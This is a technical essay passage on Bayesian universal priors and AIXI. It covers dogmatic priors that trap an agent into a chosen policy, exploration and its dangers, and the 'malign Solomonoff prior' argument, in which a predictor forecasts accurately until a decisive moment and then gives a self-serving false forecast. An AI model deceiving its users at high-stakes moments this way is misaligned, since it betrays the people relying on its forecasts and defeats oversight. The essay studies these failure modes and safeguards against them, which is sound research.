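Planning for the worst case can lower the payoff when the worst case doesn't occur. If Omega picked questions by tossing a coin, Ingrid would miss out on an average gain of 5 cents a round. Her guarantee also depends on the true distribution being in her set. A larger set is more likely to contain it but lowers the payoff she can count on, and a set that contained every distribution would give her no reason to prefer one bet to another.

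When a model has one known fault, such as ignoring uneven noise, adding the missing hypotheses is usually better than using a set of distributions, because the learner can then learn how the noise varies and use that. Sets of distributions are more useful when the missing part is an opponent, or another process that the learner could not simulate even if it knew the rules.

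## An agent that never tries anything new

In the pricing example, the firm could settle on the worse price because both of its hypotheses were false. But a learner that chooses its own actions can do badly forever even when the true environment is among its hypotheses. It gets no data about actions it never takes, and its prior can make an action look so bad that the learner never tries it. Such a prior can still dominate every computable environment and add only a few bits of log loss.

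### A universal prior over environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in each round and receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. An environment assigns a probability to each sequence of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected average reward from now on, with earlier rounds counting for more, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

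AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent of this kind. It uses a universal mixture of environments,

ξ(e | a) = w(1)·ν₁(e | a) + w(2)·ν₂(e | a) + …

where a is the sequence of actions and e is the sequence of observations and rewards. The list covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ, and like Solomonoff's forecasts it is not computable.

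For any sequence of actions, ξ assigns the resulting observations and rewards at least w(i) times the probability that environment i assigns them. AIXI therefore predicts what it sees almost as well as an agent that knew the true environment, and its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 survey of possible routes to superintelligence, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. How well it does in a particular environment depends on the prior.

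### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. Let π be a computable policy, and let T be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation from π, T pays a reward of 0 forever. A program can approximate T's probabilities from below, because it can do so for ξ and can check whether each action agrees with π. The new prior is

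ξ′ = ½·T + (ε/2)·ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every environment on the list a positive weight, so it is still universal. (The weights add up to less than 1, which semimeasures allow.)

Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and let V be the value of continuing with π according to ξ. The claim is that if V is greater than ε, the agent's only optimal action is the one π recommends.

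1. T and ξ have given the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule has not changed the ratio of their weights. T has a weight of 1/(1+ε) and ξ has ε/(1+ε).
2. T and ξ also agree about what will happen if the agent keeps following π, so under ξ′ the value of doing so is V, which is greater than ε.
3. If the agent deviates, T gives it nothing and ξ gives it at most 1. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

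With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any deviation from π will end all reward, so it deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

A revised version in Leike's thesis adds a separate threatening copy of each environment, giving the copies a total weight of 1 − ε and the originals ε. The mixture doesn't have to be one of the hypotheses, so the construction also works for Bayesian agents with much smaller classes of environments, provided that mistakes in those environments can be permanent.

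### A few bits of log loss and most of the reward

To apply the argument from dominance, we can compare the two priors' log losses. While the agent follows π, ξ′ gives the agent's observations 0.505 times the probability that ξ gives them, so its loss is 0.99 bits higher. On any other history, ξ′ gives at least 0.005 times the probability, so its loss is at most 7.6 bits higher. If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in ξ, the regret bound rises from 100 bits to 107.6. In the thesis version, the two priors make identical forecasts while the agent follows π, so there is no extra loss.

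The effect on reward can be much larger. Suppose the agent has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.02, the right one always gives 1, and π is "always pull the left lever". After a few pulls, ξ predicts that the left lever will keep giving 0.02. As long as ξ's estimate of π's value never falls below 0.01, the agent never pulls the right lever. After a thousand rounds, it has collected a total reward of 20 instead of 1,000, although it has predicted its rewards almost perfectly.

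A single pull of the right lever would correct the mistake. T assigns probability 1 to a reward of 0, so a reward of 1 would rule T out and leave the agent with ξ's forecasts. That observation would add 6.7 bits to the extra loss, bringing it to the full 7.6 bits. But the agent never pulls the lever, so it never incurs those 6.7 bits, and it gives up 0.98 of reward in every round.

Log loss can't measure this failure because regret compares two predictors on the same data. A forecaster who used ξ to predict this agent's rewards would see the same run of 0.02s and beat ξ′ by at most one bit. An agent that used ξ to choose its actions might pull the other lever and see different rewards.

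Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to sequence prediction, with a reward of 1 for each bit the agent guesses correctly. If π guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly, a dogmatic agent earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing earns 1/2. But an agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't get stuck following π. When it is almost sure that π's next guess is wrong, it expects less than ε from following π, so it loses almost nothing by deviating.

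Rewards in the distant future count for little, so the agent only has to follow π for some finite number of rounds to earn nearly what π earns. There are finitely many possible histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, so one can choose an ε smaller than all those values. So for every computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI does only about as well as that policy in every environment. In pure prediction, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the total loss, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such bound can hold for AIXI.

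### Priors and criteria that favour every policy

A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies look equally good to an agent that lives for m rounds. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior is built from a universal machine U by defining a new machine that first reads m random bits, then runs the rest of its input on U, but reverses the agent's action in each round whose random bit is 1. Whatever the agent does, the action that reaches U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so under this prior the agent's actions have no effect on its expected rewards. Even if one action has been rewarded 50 times in a row, the agent expects no more reward from it in round 51 than from the other, because a separate random bit determines whether the action is reversed in that round.

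This prior is less damaging to the argument from dominance than the dogmatic prior is. Its regret bound against the original prior is m bits over a lifetime of m rounds, which is a poor guarantee even for prediction, while the dogmatic prior's bound is only 7.6 bits however long the agent lives. The theorem would also no longer apply if the agent lived longer and the machine stayed the same.

Leike's third example, the Gödel prior, leaves the probabilities unchanged but affects AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl looks for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward its policy will earn, then follows the verified program with the highest estimate. Leike's machine works like an ordinary one, except that in round k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and outputs an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search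 never succeeds, so the machine's outputs and prior stay the same. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out the impossible value, and AIXItl never verifies any program. The two priors dominate each other with a constant of 1, but AIXItl has no policy to follow when the prior is described using Leike's machine.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some rival did at least as well as a policy π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces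 this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

Pareto optimality therefore cannot rule out even the policy of always pulling the left lever. Averaging reward over environments does rank policies, but the ranking depends on how the environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. But suppose the measure puts a weight of 0.001 on ξ and 0.999 on an environment in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to 0 forever. A deterministic policy then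 scores more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first action. For some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing therefore scores close to the maximum.

### Whether such priors are unnatural

An obvious objection is that nobody would build an agent with a machine designed to make one policy look compulsory, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. To make "unnatural" precise, they consider requiring that a machine and some ordinary reference machine can each imitate the other with a short piece of code. The table gives upper bounds on the code lengths needed, omitting constants that depend only on the ordinary machine.

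| Prior | Bits needed to imitate the ordinary machine on the altered one | Bits needed to imitate the altered machine on the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | m, the agent's lifetime | Enough to describe m |
| Dogmatic prior | log₂(1/ε), rounded up, so 7 for ε = 0.01 | Enough to describe π and ε |
| Gödel prior | 0 | Enough to describe Peano arithmetic |

The requirement would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long life. It would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors, because "always pull the left lever" is a short description and 7 bits is a short code. Excluding them would require a very tight limit, and Leike and Hutter point out that the choice of reference machine would still be arbitrary. Müller's attempt to find a machine-independent prior does not help either.

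A more promising requirement is that the prior treat high and low rewards symmetrically. T has an opposite, an environment identical to it except that the reward is 1 forever after a deviation, and the two have programs of about the same length. If the prior gave both the same weight, they would offset each other, and the agent would expect about 1/2 from deviating. It would stay with π only if it expected at least about that much from π. Legg and Veness suggested a symmetric prior of this general kind in 2013, so that an agent acting at random would score 1/2 for intelligence. But symmetry is an assumption about the world, and dominance does not support it, because the symmetric and dogmatic priors dominate each other.

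Even a natural prior would solve only part of the problem. Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of positive weights makes a Bayesian agent optimal in the long run in every computable environment. Suppose one action always pays 1/2, and another gives zero reward for a long stretch before the agent can choose again. These stretches grow longer over time. If the agent kept trying the second action forever, it would learn to predict these losses, and its expected reward at those moments would approach zero. But the agent always gives the true environment some weight, and the first action pays 1/2 there, so the expected reward of the best policy can't approach zero. The agent must therefore stop trying the second action at some point. Now take an environment that is identical up to that point, after which the second action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, and from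 then on the value of its policy is 1/2 below the best available. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

However, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal for any positive prior weights if it looks further ahead as time goes on, and if the true environment and all the agent's hypotheses have a finite number of states, any of which the agent can always get back to. Exploring the whole environment then takes a fixed amount of time, which becomes a negligible part of the future the agent cares about. If the agent doesn't look further ahead over time, a dogmatic prior can still trap it.

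### Adding exploration

An agent can also explore more than its prior recommends, as AIQI does in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but in a fixed share of rounds it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its policy's value eventually stays within that tolerance of the best possible. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this in all computable environments for a tolerance below 1/4.

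The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. Its mixture then dominates the true predictor, and Kim and Lee use this to prove that its predictions become accurate. Dominance is useful here because AIQI also explores at random, which ensures that it keeps collecting data about every action.

With the two levers, an agent that chooses at random in 1 per cent of rounds pulls the right lever about once in 200 rounds. The first such pull rules out T. If the agent then expects the right lever to keep giving reward, it earns about 0.995 a round, losing half a per cent of the attainable reward because it continues to explore.

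Other methods explore less as the agent learns. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, starts exploring when it expects to gain enough information and continues for its effective horizon, the length of future that matters to its decisions. Its average shortfall tends to zero if this horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Exploring once is generally not enough, because an unused action may become valuable later.

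Thompson sampling, which the firm in the pricing example used, relies on chance instead. In Leike's version, the agent follows the best policy for each environment it draws for a while before drawing again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in a countable class, whatever the positive weights. An intuitive explanation divides the environments the agent might draw into three groups:

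- Some recommend a policy that works well in the true environment.
- Some promise too much, so the agent is disappointed when it follows their advice, and they lose weight.
- Some promise too little. The agent may learn nothing from following their advice, but it will sometimes draw an environment from the first group, do better than the third group predicted, and reduce their weight.

The true environment is always in the first group, so the agent keeps some chance of drawing a good one. Leike's full proof uses a different argument, because a bad result in a random environment might be due to chance.

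The theorem gives no rate, and a dogmatic prior can make the wait very long. Suppose the true environment is the two-lever one and has a weight of 1 in 1,000 within ξ. With ε = 0.01, the agent has at least about a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking that environment on each draw, so it may need about 100,000 draws. With ε equal to one in a million, it may need about a billion. The largest possible extra log loss rises only from 7.6 to 20.9 bits, but the wait doubles with each additional bit.

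Thompson sampling can also explore too much. In another of Leike's examples, a safe lever pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of n other levers pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose n = 100 and the safe lever pays 0.999. A Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected total reward over 100 rounds pulls the safe lever every time and earns 0.1 less than it would have by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries the other levers one after another and earns about 50 less.

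### When exploring is dangerous

An agent that tries everything will also try actions that cause permanent harm. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever policy it uses, its total loss will grow in proportion to time in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the doors. Leike therefore proves a guarantee on total reward only for environments where the harm from past mistakes fades. In those environments, under some conditions on how the agent values the future, Thompson sampling's average loss per round tends to zero.

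Without that assumption, long-run optimality is a weak standard. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, because all its remaining actions are equally bad and so any choice is optimal. An agent can only be sure of meeting it in every environment by entering the traps, since any of them might contain something valuable. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp takes actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely damaging or dangerous.

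The threat described by a dogmatic prior could also be real. If the agent lives in T, following π is the best it can do, and a single random pull of the wrong lever ends all reward. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of this is right to leave the lever alone, given what it believes. The objection must therefore be that the agent had no good reason to start with that belief. The regret bound gives no grounds for this objection, because the bound is nearly the same with the belief as without it.

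### Agents that also predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, extends AIXI to agents that regard themselves as part of the world. It acknowledges that AIXI's performance depends on the prior, and that the usual weights of 2^(−K) don't guarantee good performance because some choices of reference machine make them dogmatic.

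The agents in the paper have hypotheses about whole universes, including their own behaviour. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, and they treat what they do as evidence about which universe they are in. This can help two similar agents cooperate, since each can expect the other to choose as it does. But it also allows a new form of dogmatic belief. To keep avoiding the right lever, an ordinary AIXI agent would have to believe that pulling it causes punishment. An embedded agent could instead believe that agents who pull the right lever tend to live in universes with low rewards, even if the lever itself is harmless. Either belief stops the agent from pulling the lever, so it never learns whether the belief is true.

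The same problem can affect a whole group of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any shared environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy its best response and that the agent's observations never contradict. For example, two companies could keep using a strategy that is bad for both because each is sure that any change would be ruinous.

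The paper suggests adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents, but warns that random exploration could disable an agent permanently. It leaves open how an agent can test its beliefs about untried actions without taking that risk.

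## Hypotheses that predict well until a costly moment

An agent with a dogmatic prior never discovers its mistake, because it never takes the action that would reveal it. A learner that only forecasts does discover when a hypothesis is wrong, but possibly at the moment when a wrong forecast does the most harm. A bound on total log loss doesn't rule this out, because the total doesn't weight each round's loss by what is at stake.

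### A million-dollar bet in round 1,001

Suppose the data are all 1s. The true hypothesis always predicts 1 with certainty and has a starting weight of 0.1. A rival with a weight of 0.9 makes the same predictions for the first thousand rounds, then predicts 0 with certainty in round 1,001. Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged while they agree. In round 1,001 the mixture therefore assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the observed 1 and loses log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. The rival's weight then falls to zero, and the mixture loses nothing more. Its total regret is 3.3 bits, the most the bound allows.

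Suppose the learner bets on the symbol it finds more probable and loses its stake when it is wrong. If it stakes $1 in each of the first thousand rounds and $1 million in the next, it loses the million. If the large bet had come one round earlier or later, the mistake would have cost $1, but the log loss would have been the same 3.3 bits.

Hutter's bound on decision losses holds here too, but it measures losses in units of the largest loss possible in a single round, which is $1 million in this case. If the learner gives the truth a weight of 0.1, and a competitor who knows the truth loses nothing, the learner can lose at most 2·ln 10 ≈ 4.6 units. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to $4.6 million.

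The starting weight of the true hypothesis limits how many times false hypotheses can mislead the mixture. Suppose the true hypothesis is deterministic. Each time the mixture gives a probability of 0.1 or less to what it correctly predicts, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by at least ten. A weight can't exceed 1, so a starting weight of w allows at most log₁₀(1/w) such errors. That is one error for a weight of 0.1, three for 0.001 and 30 for 2⁻¹⁰⁰. False hypotheses can cause this maximum number of errors if each has nine-tenths of the weight left by the previous ones and they fail on different dates.

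The bound on total error can be recomputed at any point, using the weight that the true hypothesis has by then. Hutter derives such a bound for the universal prior. After n symbols, the expected error still to come is at most proportional to K(n) plus the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who has the data so far, up to a constant. If every observation is the same million-bit image, the original bound allows about a million errors, while the new one allows only a handful after the first image. Any of those remaining errors could still come next, and Hutter acknowledges that bounds on the total give no guarantee about the next observation.

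### Few errors, unlimited costs

Two participants in an online discussion of induction disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a learner will make only a bounded number of anti-inductive errors (forecasts that a long-standing pattern is about to end) unless it gives induction an absurdly small prior probability of working. A learner that expects the pattern to end on one particular day still forecasts sensibly on almost every other day.

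The other participant replied that a single error can lose any amount of utility. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that God will send everyone who ever lived to hell on 1 January 2050 unless you enter a monastery and break off contact with the world. Nothing that happens before that date counts against the belief, so you give up whatever else you would have done with your life. The log loss may even be zero, because if you enter the monastery, the belief correctly predicts that the date will pass without incident.

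The same participant thought that the dominance argument for the universal prior persuades people more than it should, and admitted being impressed by it at first. People learn that using the universal prior instead of the right one adds only a limited number of errors, and conclude that someone has already found the right prior or that nobody needs to. The first participant answered that a single error can always be ruinous, and that avoiding especially harmful mistakes is a further requirement only when welfare matters as well as accuracy. That is a fair defence of the claim about errors, but it doesn't defend the argument from dominance, because that argument ends by recommending a prior to use, and most people who use a prior will act on its forecasts.

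### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The betting example simply assumed that the rival outweighed the truth. Under the universal prior, one would expect the truth to outweigh the rival. A program that prints 1s until round T and then a 0 has to specify T, so for most large values of T it has far less weight than the plain program for 1s. A rival that fails at a chosen moment is dangerous only if its program is shorter than the true one even after specifying that moment. A difference of 3.2 bits is enough to give the rival odds of nine to one.

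In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs may exist. Mark Xu states the argument more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It starts with a hypothetical case in which people use the universal prior to predict the signal from a camera and base an important decision on the forecast.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A short program simulates a whole universe with simple laws. | The prior does not penalise long running times. |
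| Intelligent beings evolve there and come to control much of it. | Simple laws and a simple starting state are enough for life. |
| Some of them realise that their universe has weight in the universal prior, and try to use this to affect other universes. | They care about other universes, and can spare the computing power. |
| They work out who uses the prior for important decisions and what data those users see. | They can simulate or estimate the users' worlds very accurately. |
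| They write their forecasts of the data into the part of their universe that the program prints. | They can guess which part that is and control it. |
| At a decisive moment they switch to a false forecast that serves their aims. | Until then, their program has as much weight as the true one, or more. |

The program doesn't have to contain the date of the switch, because the beings choose it. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complex than one that stays honest. The program specifies only a universe and a place to read from, and running the program produces both the honest forecasts and the later deception.

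Xu estimates how short such a program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rule in as few as 6 bytes in one language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals, and concludes that the total is plausibly between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure is a guess, since nobody knows of a pattern that produces intelligent life.

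The true program also has to be long, because it must describe our universe and then pick out one camera in it. The beings can pick out the camera in fewer bits, because they need not consider every place data could come from. Xu supposes that they consider only users whose universal machine gives the beings' universe a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and then only the most important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Concentrating their forecasts on so few cases multiplies the probability of each by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. If the two programs were otherwise equally long, the true program would have a probability of one in a billion or less at the decisive moment.

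### Whether the beings could do it

Beings inside a program can't see its output. In the discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic of Christiano's argument considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even if the beings knew every law of their world, they could still have 3⁸⁰ possibilities to choose from, with no evidence for any of them. However intelligent they are, they can't guess better than chance. The critic adds that sensible beings wouldn't spend resources on something so unlikely to succeed.

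Christiano replies that the true program faces the same difficulty, because no simple output instruction reads a camera on Earth and a program that does so needs a great deal of extra machinery. The relevant comparison is between all the output rules (ways of reading data out of a universe) that happen to pick up that camera and all those that pick up something an advanced civilisation could control. Such a civilisation could write its message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. It might also need little effort, since deciding to make the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent would lose it about 7 bits. This answers the objection that the task is impossible, but neither side has a way to measure the two sets of output rules.

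The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out a second difficulty, which is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. They can at most simulate people who use a computable substitute. But a substitute good enough for practical use would give more weight to fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. So although the beings can influence the universal prior, they have almost no influence on the priors they can simulate. If the substitute does run their program, their simulation of it contains a slower copy of themselves, so it can't show what they will do before they do it.

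A commenter replies that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The essay's author answers that a small error in an idealisation can change the result completely, as when a model of airflow leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing. The expert also has an easier task than the beings, who have to predict the users' data almost perfectly. One confident mistake about a symbol removes their program from the mixture, and guessing on 40 symbols uses up an advantage of 40 bits.

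Xu suggests that rival civilisations might not cancel one another out, because weights fall exponentially with program length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a given decision could outweigh the rest. If a hundred were equally simple, each could make the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent.

### Whether the simulation deserves the weight

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because a learner may be right to take seriously the possibility that it lives in a simulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) partly retracts this objection. The universal prior does not condition on the fact that someone is running a predictor. The data could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to explain why they come from a sensor attached to a decision maker. A hypothesis about simulators who are interested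 only in decision makers already includes that explanation. A person who knows that predictors exist only where someone has built them would not give the simulation hypothesis this advantage.

The number of simulations might also increase their combined weight. Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, in which a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the user's planet. If pointing to one of them takes as many bits as pointing to the real planet in its own universe, their combined weight is a trillion times as large. But if a program first has to locate the simulations and then specify one of them, the second step takes 40 extra bits, and the trillion simulations together weigh no more than one would. The conclusion depends on details of the pointers that nobody has worked out.

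Dai adds that simulators could keep restarting from an unaltered copy of the real world, so an uneventful history would never be evidence against their existence. Wyeth replies that each hypothesis must also specify the moment of intervention. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and the learner should eventually conclude that nobody will intervene. But K(n), the length of the shortest description of moment n, grows so slowly that the possibility of intervention could affect the learner's decisions for many years. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument that the universal prior is malign, but thinks it requires a great deal, including life that evolves early, enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

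David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument doesn't require the universal prior. Suppose a government asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will look back with more approval on war or on concessions to a neighbouring alien civilisation. Ordinary calculation favours war, but if the oracle assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, its best forecast of what it will observe depends on what the simulators intend. A different prior would carry the same danger if it also gave simulations a high probability.

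### What dominance contributes

In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one participant proposes a computable version of Solomonoff's method that mixes all programs up to a certain length and running time. Its extra loss relative to any program in the mixture has the usual bound, which the participant gives as a reason to trust it. Another replies that a predictor with its own goals would also have an excellent average record. It could stay well within the bound and make false forecasts only when they best served those goals.

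The reply is correct. Dominance ensures that the true hypothesis is in the mixture with a fixed positive weight, but not that it outweighs its rivals when someone uses the forecast. Suppose that a malign program is 40 bits shorter than the true one on one universal machine and 20 bits longer on another. At the decisive moment, the first machine's prior gives the false forecast a trillion times the weight of the true one, while the second's gives the true forecast a million times the weight of the false one. The two priors dominate each other, and the difference between them is 60 bits, the kind of constant that the third step of the argument from dominance treats as small.

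The bound implies that the danger passes. If the source is computable, the expected error still to come tends to zero, so a learner that has seen enough data before anyone relies on it will be safe. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and the guarantee assumes that the forecasts don't influence the data. That assumption fails in the case that worries Christiano, where people act on the forecasts.

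### Penalising slow programs

A speed prior reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. In the version Xu describes, a program's penalty is its length plus the logarithm of its running time. A program that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to simulate a universe loses 100 bits, more than twice the 30-to-40-bit advantage Xu estimates.

The penalty also applies to slow true hypotheses, and it grows with the data. If the program for the true source takes n² steps to print n symbols, the regret bound increases by 2·log₂ n, or about 40 bits after a million symbols. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound increases by n bits and no longer guarantees anything on binary data. The learner therefore gives up the constant bound that was the reason for choosing a universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's essay notes that a strict time limit would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes a vast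 amount of computation. The defender of time limits answers that most of science consists of approximations that take little computation, and that a predictor only has to work well.

Favoring fast programs is also an imperfect safeguard. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain slow parts. For example, a program might search for a neural network and then use it to classify images. A fast network could take longer to find, so the fastest program overall may use a slow one, and the slow network's extra computing time could serve other purposes.

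Xu also suggests leaving the weights unchanged and making the choice of universal machine depend on precise historical details, so that distant beings could not tell which users to target. This preserves dominance, but it fails if those beings can simulate the history with little computation or coordinate with one another.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A learner can also decline to act on a forecast when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose it asks a human for the answer whenever two hypotheses that each have at least 10 per cent of the current weight predict different answers. In the betting example, the true hypothesis has exactly 10 per cent of the weight, so the learner asks in round 1,001 and keeps its million dollars.

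If all the hypotheses are deterministic and the true one starts with at least 10 per cent of the weight, the learner never makes a mistake without asking first, and it asks at most 21 times. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with at least 10 per cent of the weight, which multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by at least 1/0.9. After 21 answers, the true hypothesis has more than 90 per cent of the weight, so no rival can reach the threshold.

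This method uses dominance well because it needs only a lower limit on the weight of the truth, not a majority. But the limit has to be known and reasonably large. If malign programs leave the truth with only a billionth of the weight, a threshold of 10 per cent excludes it, and the leading hypotheses may all agree on the same false forecast. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion restores the guarantee, but the same calculation then gives a maximum of about 20 billion requests for help. The learner also can no longer act alone, and it needs someone who can supply the right answer before the decision is due.

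## Neural networks as approximations of a universal prior

The universal prior can't be computed, and by Putnam's argument no computable prior dominates all the others. But some researchers think neural networks can learn to predict roughly as the universal prior would. If so, dominance might still be a reason for engineers to build one kind of learner rather than another.

### Networks trained on random programs

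Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested this idea directly in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They designed a universal programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs in it, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Solomonoff's prior also comes from running a universal machine on random input, but the researchers stopped each program after 1,000 steps and limited its output to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

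These limits make the prior computable, and it still has the usual regret bound against every program that fits within them. If the seven instructions were equally likely, a program of 20 instructions would have a weight of 7⁻²⁰, so the regret against it would be at most about 56 bits. By comparison, uniform guessing loses 1,046 bits over 256 symbols.

Sampling some programs more often than others raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, without the limits, the resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions. This useful change therefore preserves dominance, but dominance gives no reason to make it, since the old and new priors dominate each other.

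The experiments compared transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, with several kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory. The best-known recurrent network tested was the LSTM. The researchers trained three sizes of each network on 64 million sequences. Besides data from random programs, they used two simpler kinds: Markov sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits, and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

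| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markov sources | New sequences of the same length | The largest transformer matches the optimal Bayesian predictor, and the largest LSTM comes close |
| Markov sources | Sequences four times as long | LSTMs do best, and transformers fail |
| Algorithmic tasks | New sequences of the same length | The largest transformer does best by a clear margin |
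| Algorithmic tasks | Sequences four times as long | Transformers fail |
| Random programs | Outputs of new random programs | All networks beat a loose upper bound on the universal prior's loss, and larger networks generally do better |
| Random programs | Algorithmic tasks | Transformers show a small gain in accuracy |
| Random programs | Markov sources | LSTMs benefit most from the training |

The researchers calculated the upper bound in the fifth row from the length of the program that produced each output, after removing redundant instructions. A shorter program might print the same output, so the universal prior's loss could be much lower than the bound. Beating the bound shows that the networks found real patterns, but not that they came close to the universal prior.

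### How a network comes to act as a mixture

A network trained on many tasks learns to forecast like a Bayesian mixture of them. Suppose half of its training sequences come from an "even" coin, which gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and half from a "tilted" coin, which gives it 3/4. Out of a million sequences, about 37,500 begin with 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. About 29,700 of these come from "tilted" and 7,800 from "even", so about 26,200 of them, or 70 per cent, continue with a 1. Giving 1 a probability of 0.70 therefore minimises the average log loss on the next symbol. The equal mixture of the two coins makes the same forecast, because Bayes' rule raises the weight of "tilted" from 50 to 79 per cent after these six symbols, and 79 per cent is also the share of the 37,500 sequences that come from "tilted".

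The same holds for any set of tasks. Let ξ be the mixture that weights each task by its share of the training data, and let ρ be the network's prior. Then

average log loss of ρ = average log loss of ξ + D(ξ‖ρ),

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two priors agree. Training that minimises log loss therefore pushes the network towards ξ. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the calculations it performs on the symbols so far. Researchers call this in-context learning.

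A network can reach ξ exactly only if it can represent ξ and training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. But in the experiment with Markov sources, the largest transformer's forecasts nearly matched those of context tree weighting, an algorithm that calculates the exact mixture for such sources. The account is therefore accurate in at least one case that researchers can check.

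### Rare tasks and unfamiliar ones

A perfectly trained network would dominate each training task, up to the length of the training sequences, with a constant equal to the task's share of the data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examines what happens when training is slightly imperfect. Suppose the network's total log loss is on average η bits higher than the mixture's. For a task with weight w, the expected sum of the network's squared errors is at most about

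1.1·(log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For the exact mixture, the limit is about 0.7·log₂(1/w), which is about 14 when w is one in a million. With the same w, an η of 0.01 bits raises the limit to about 11,000.

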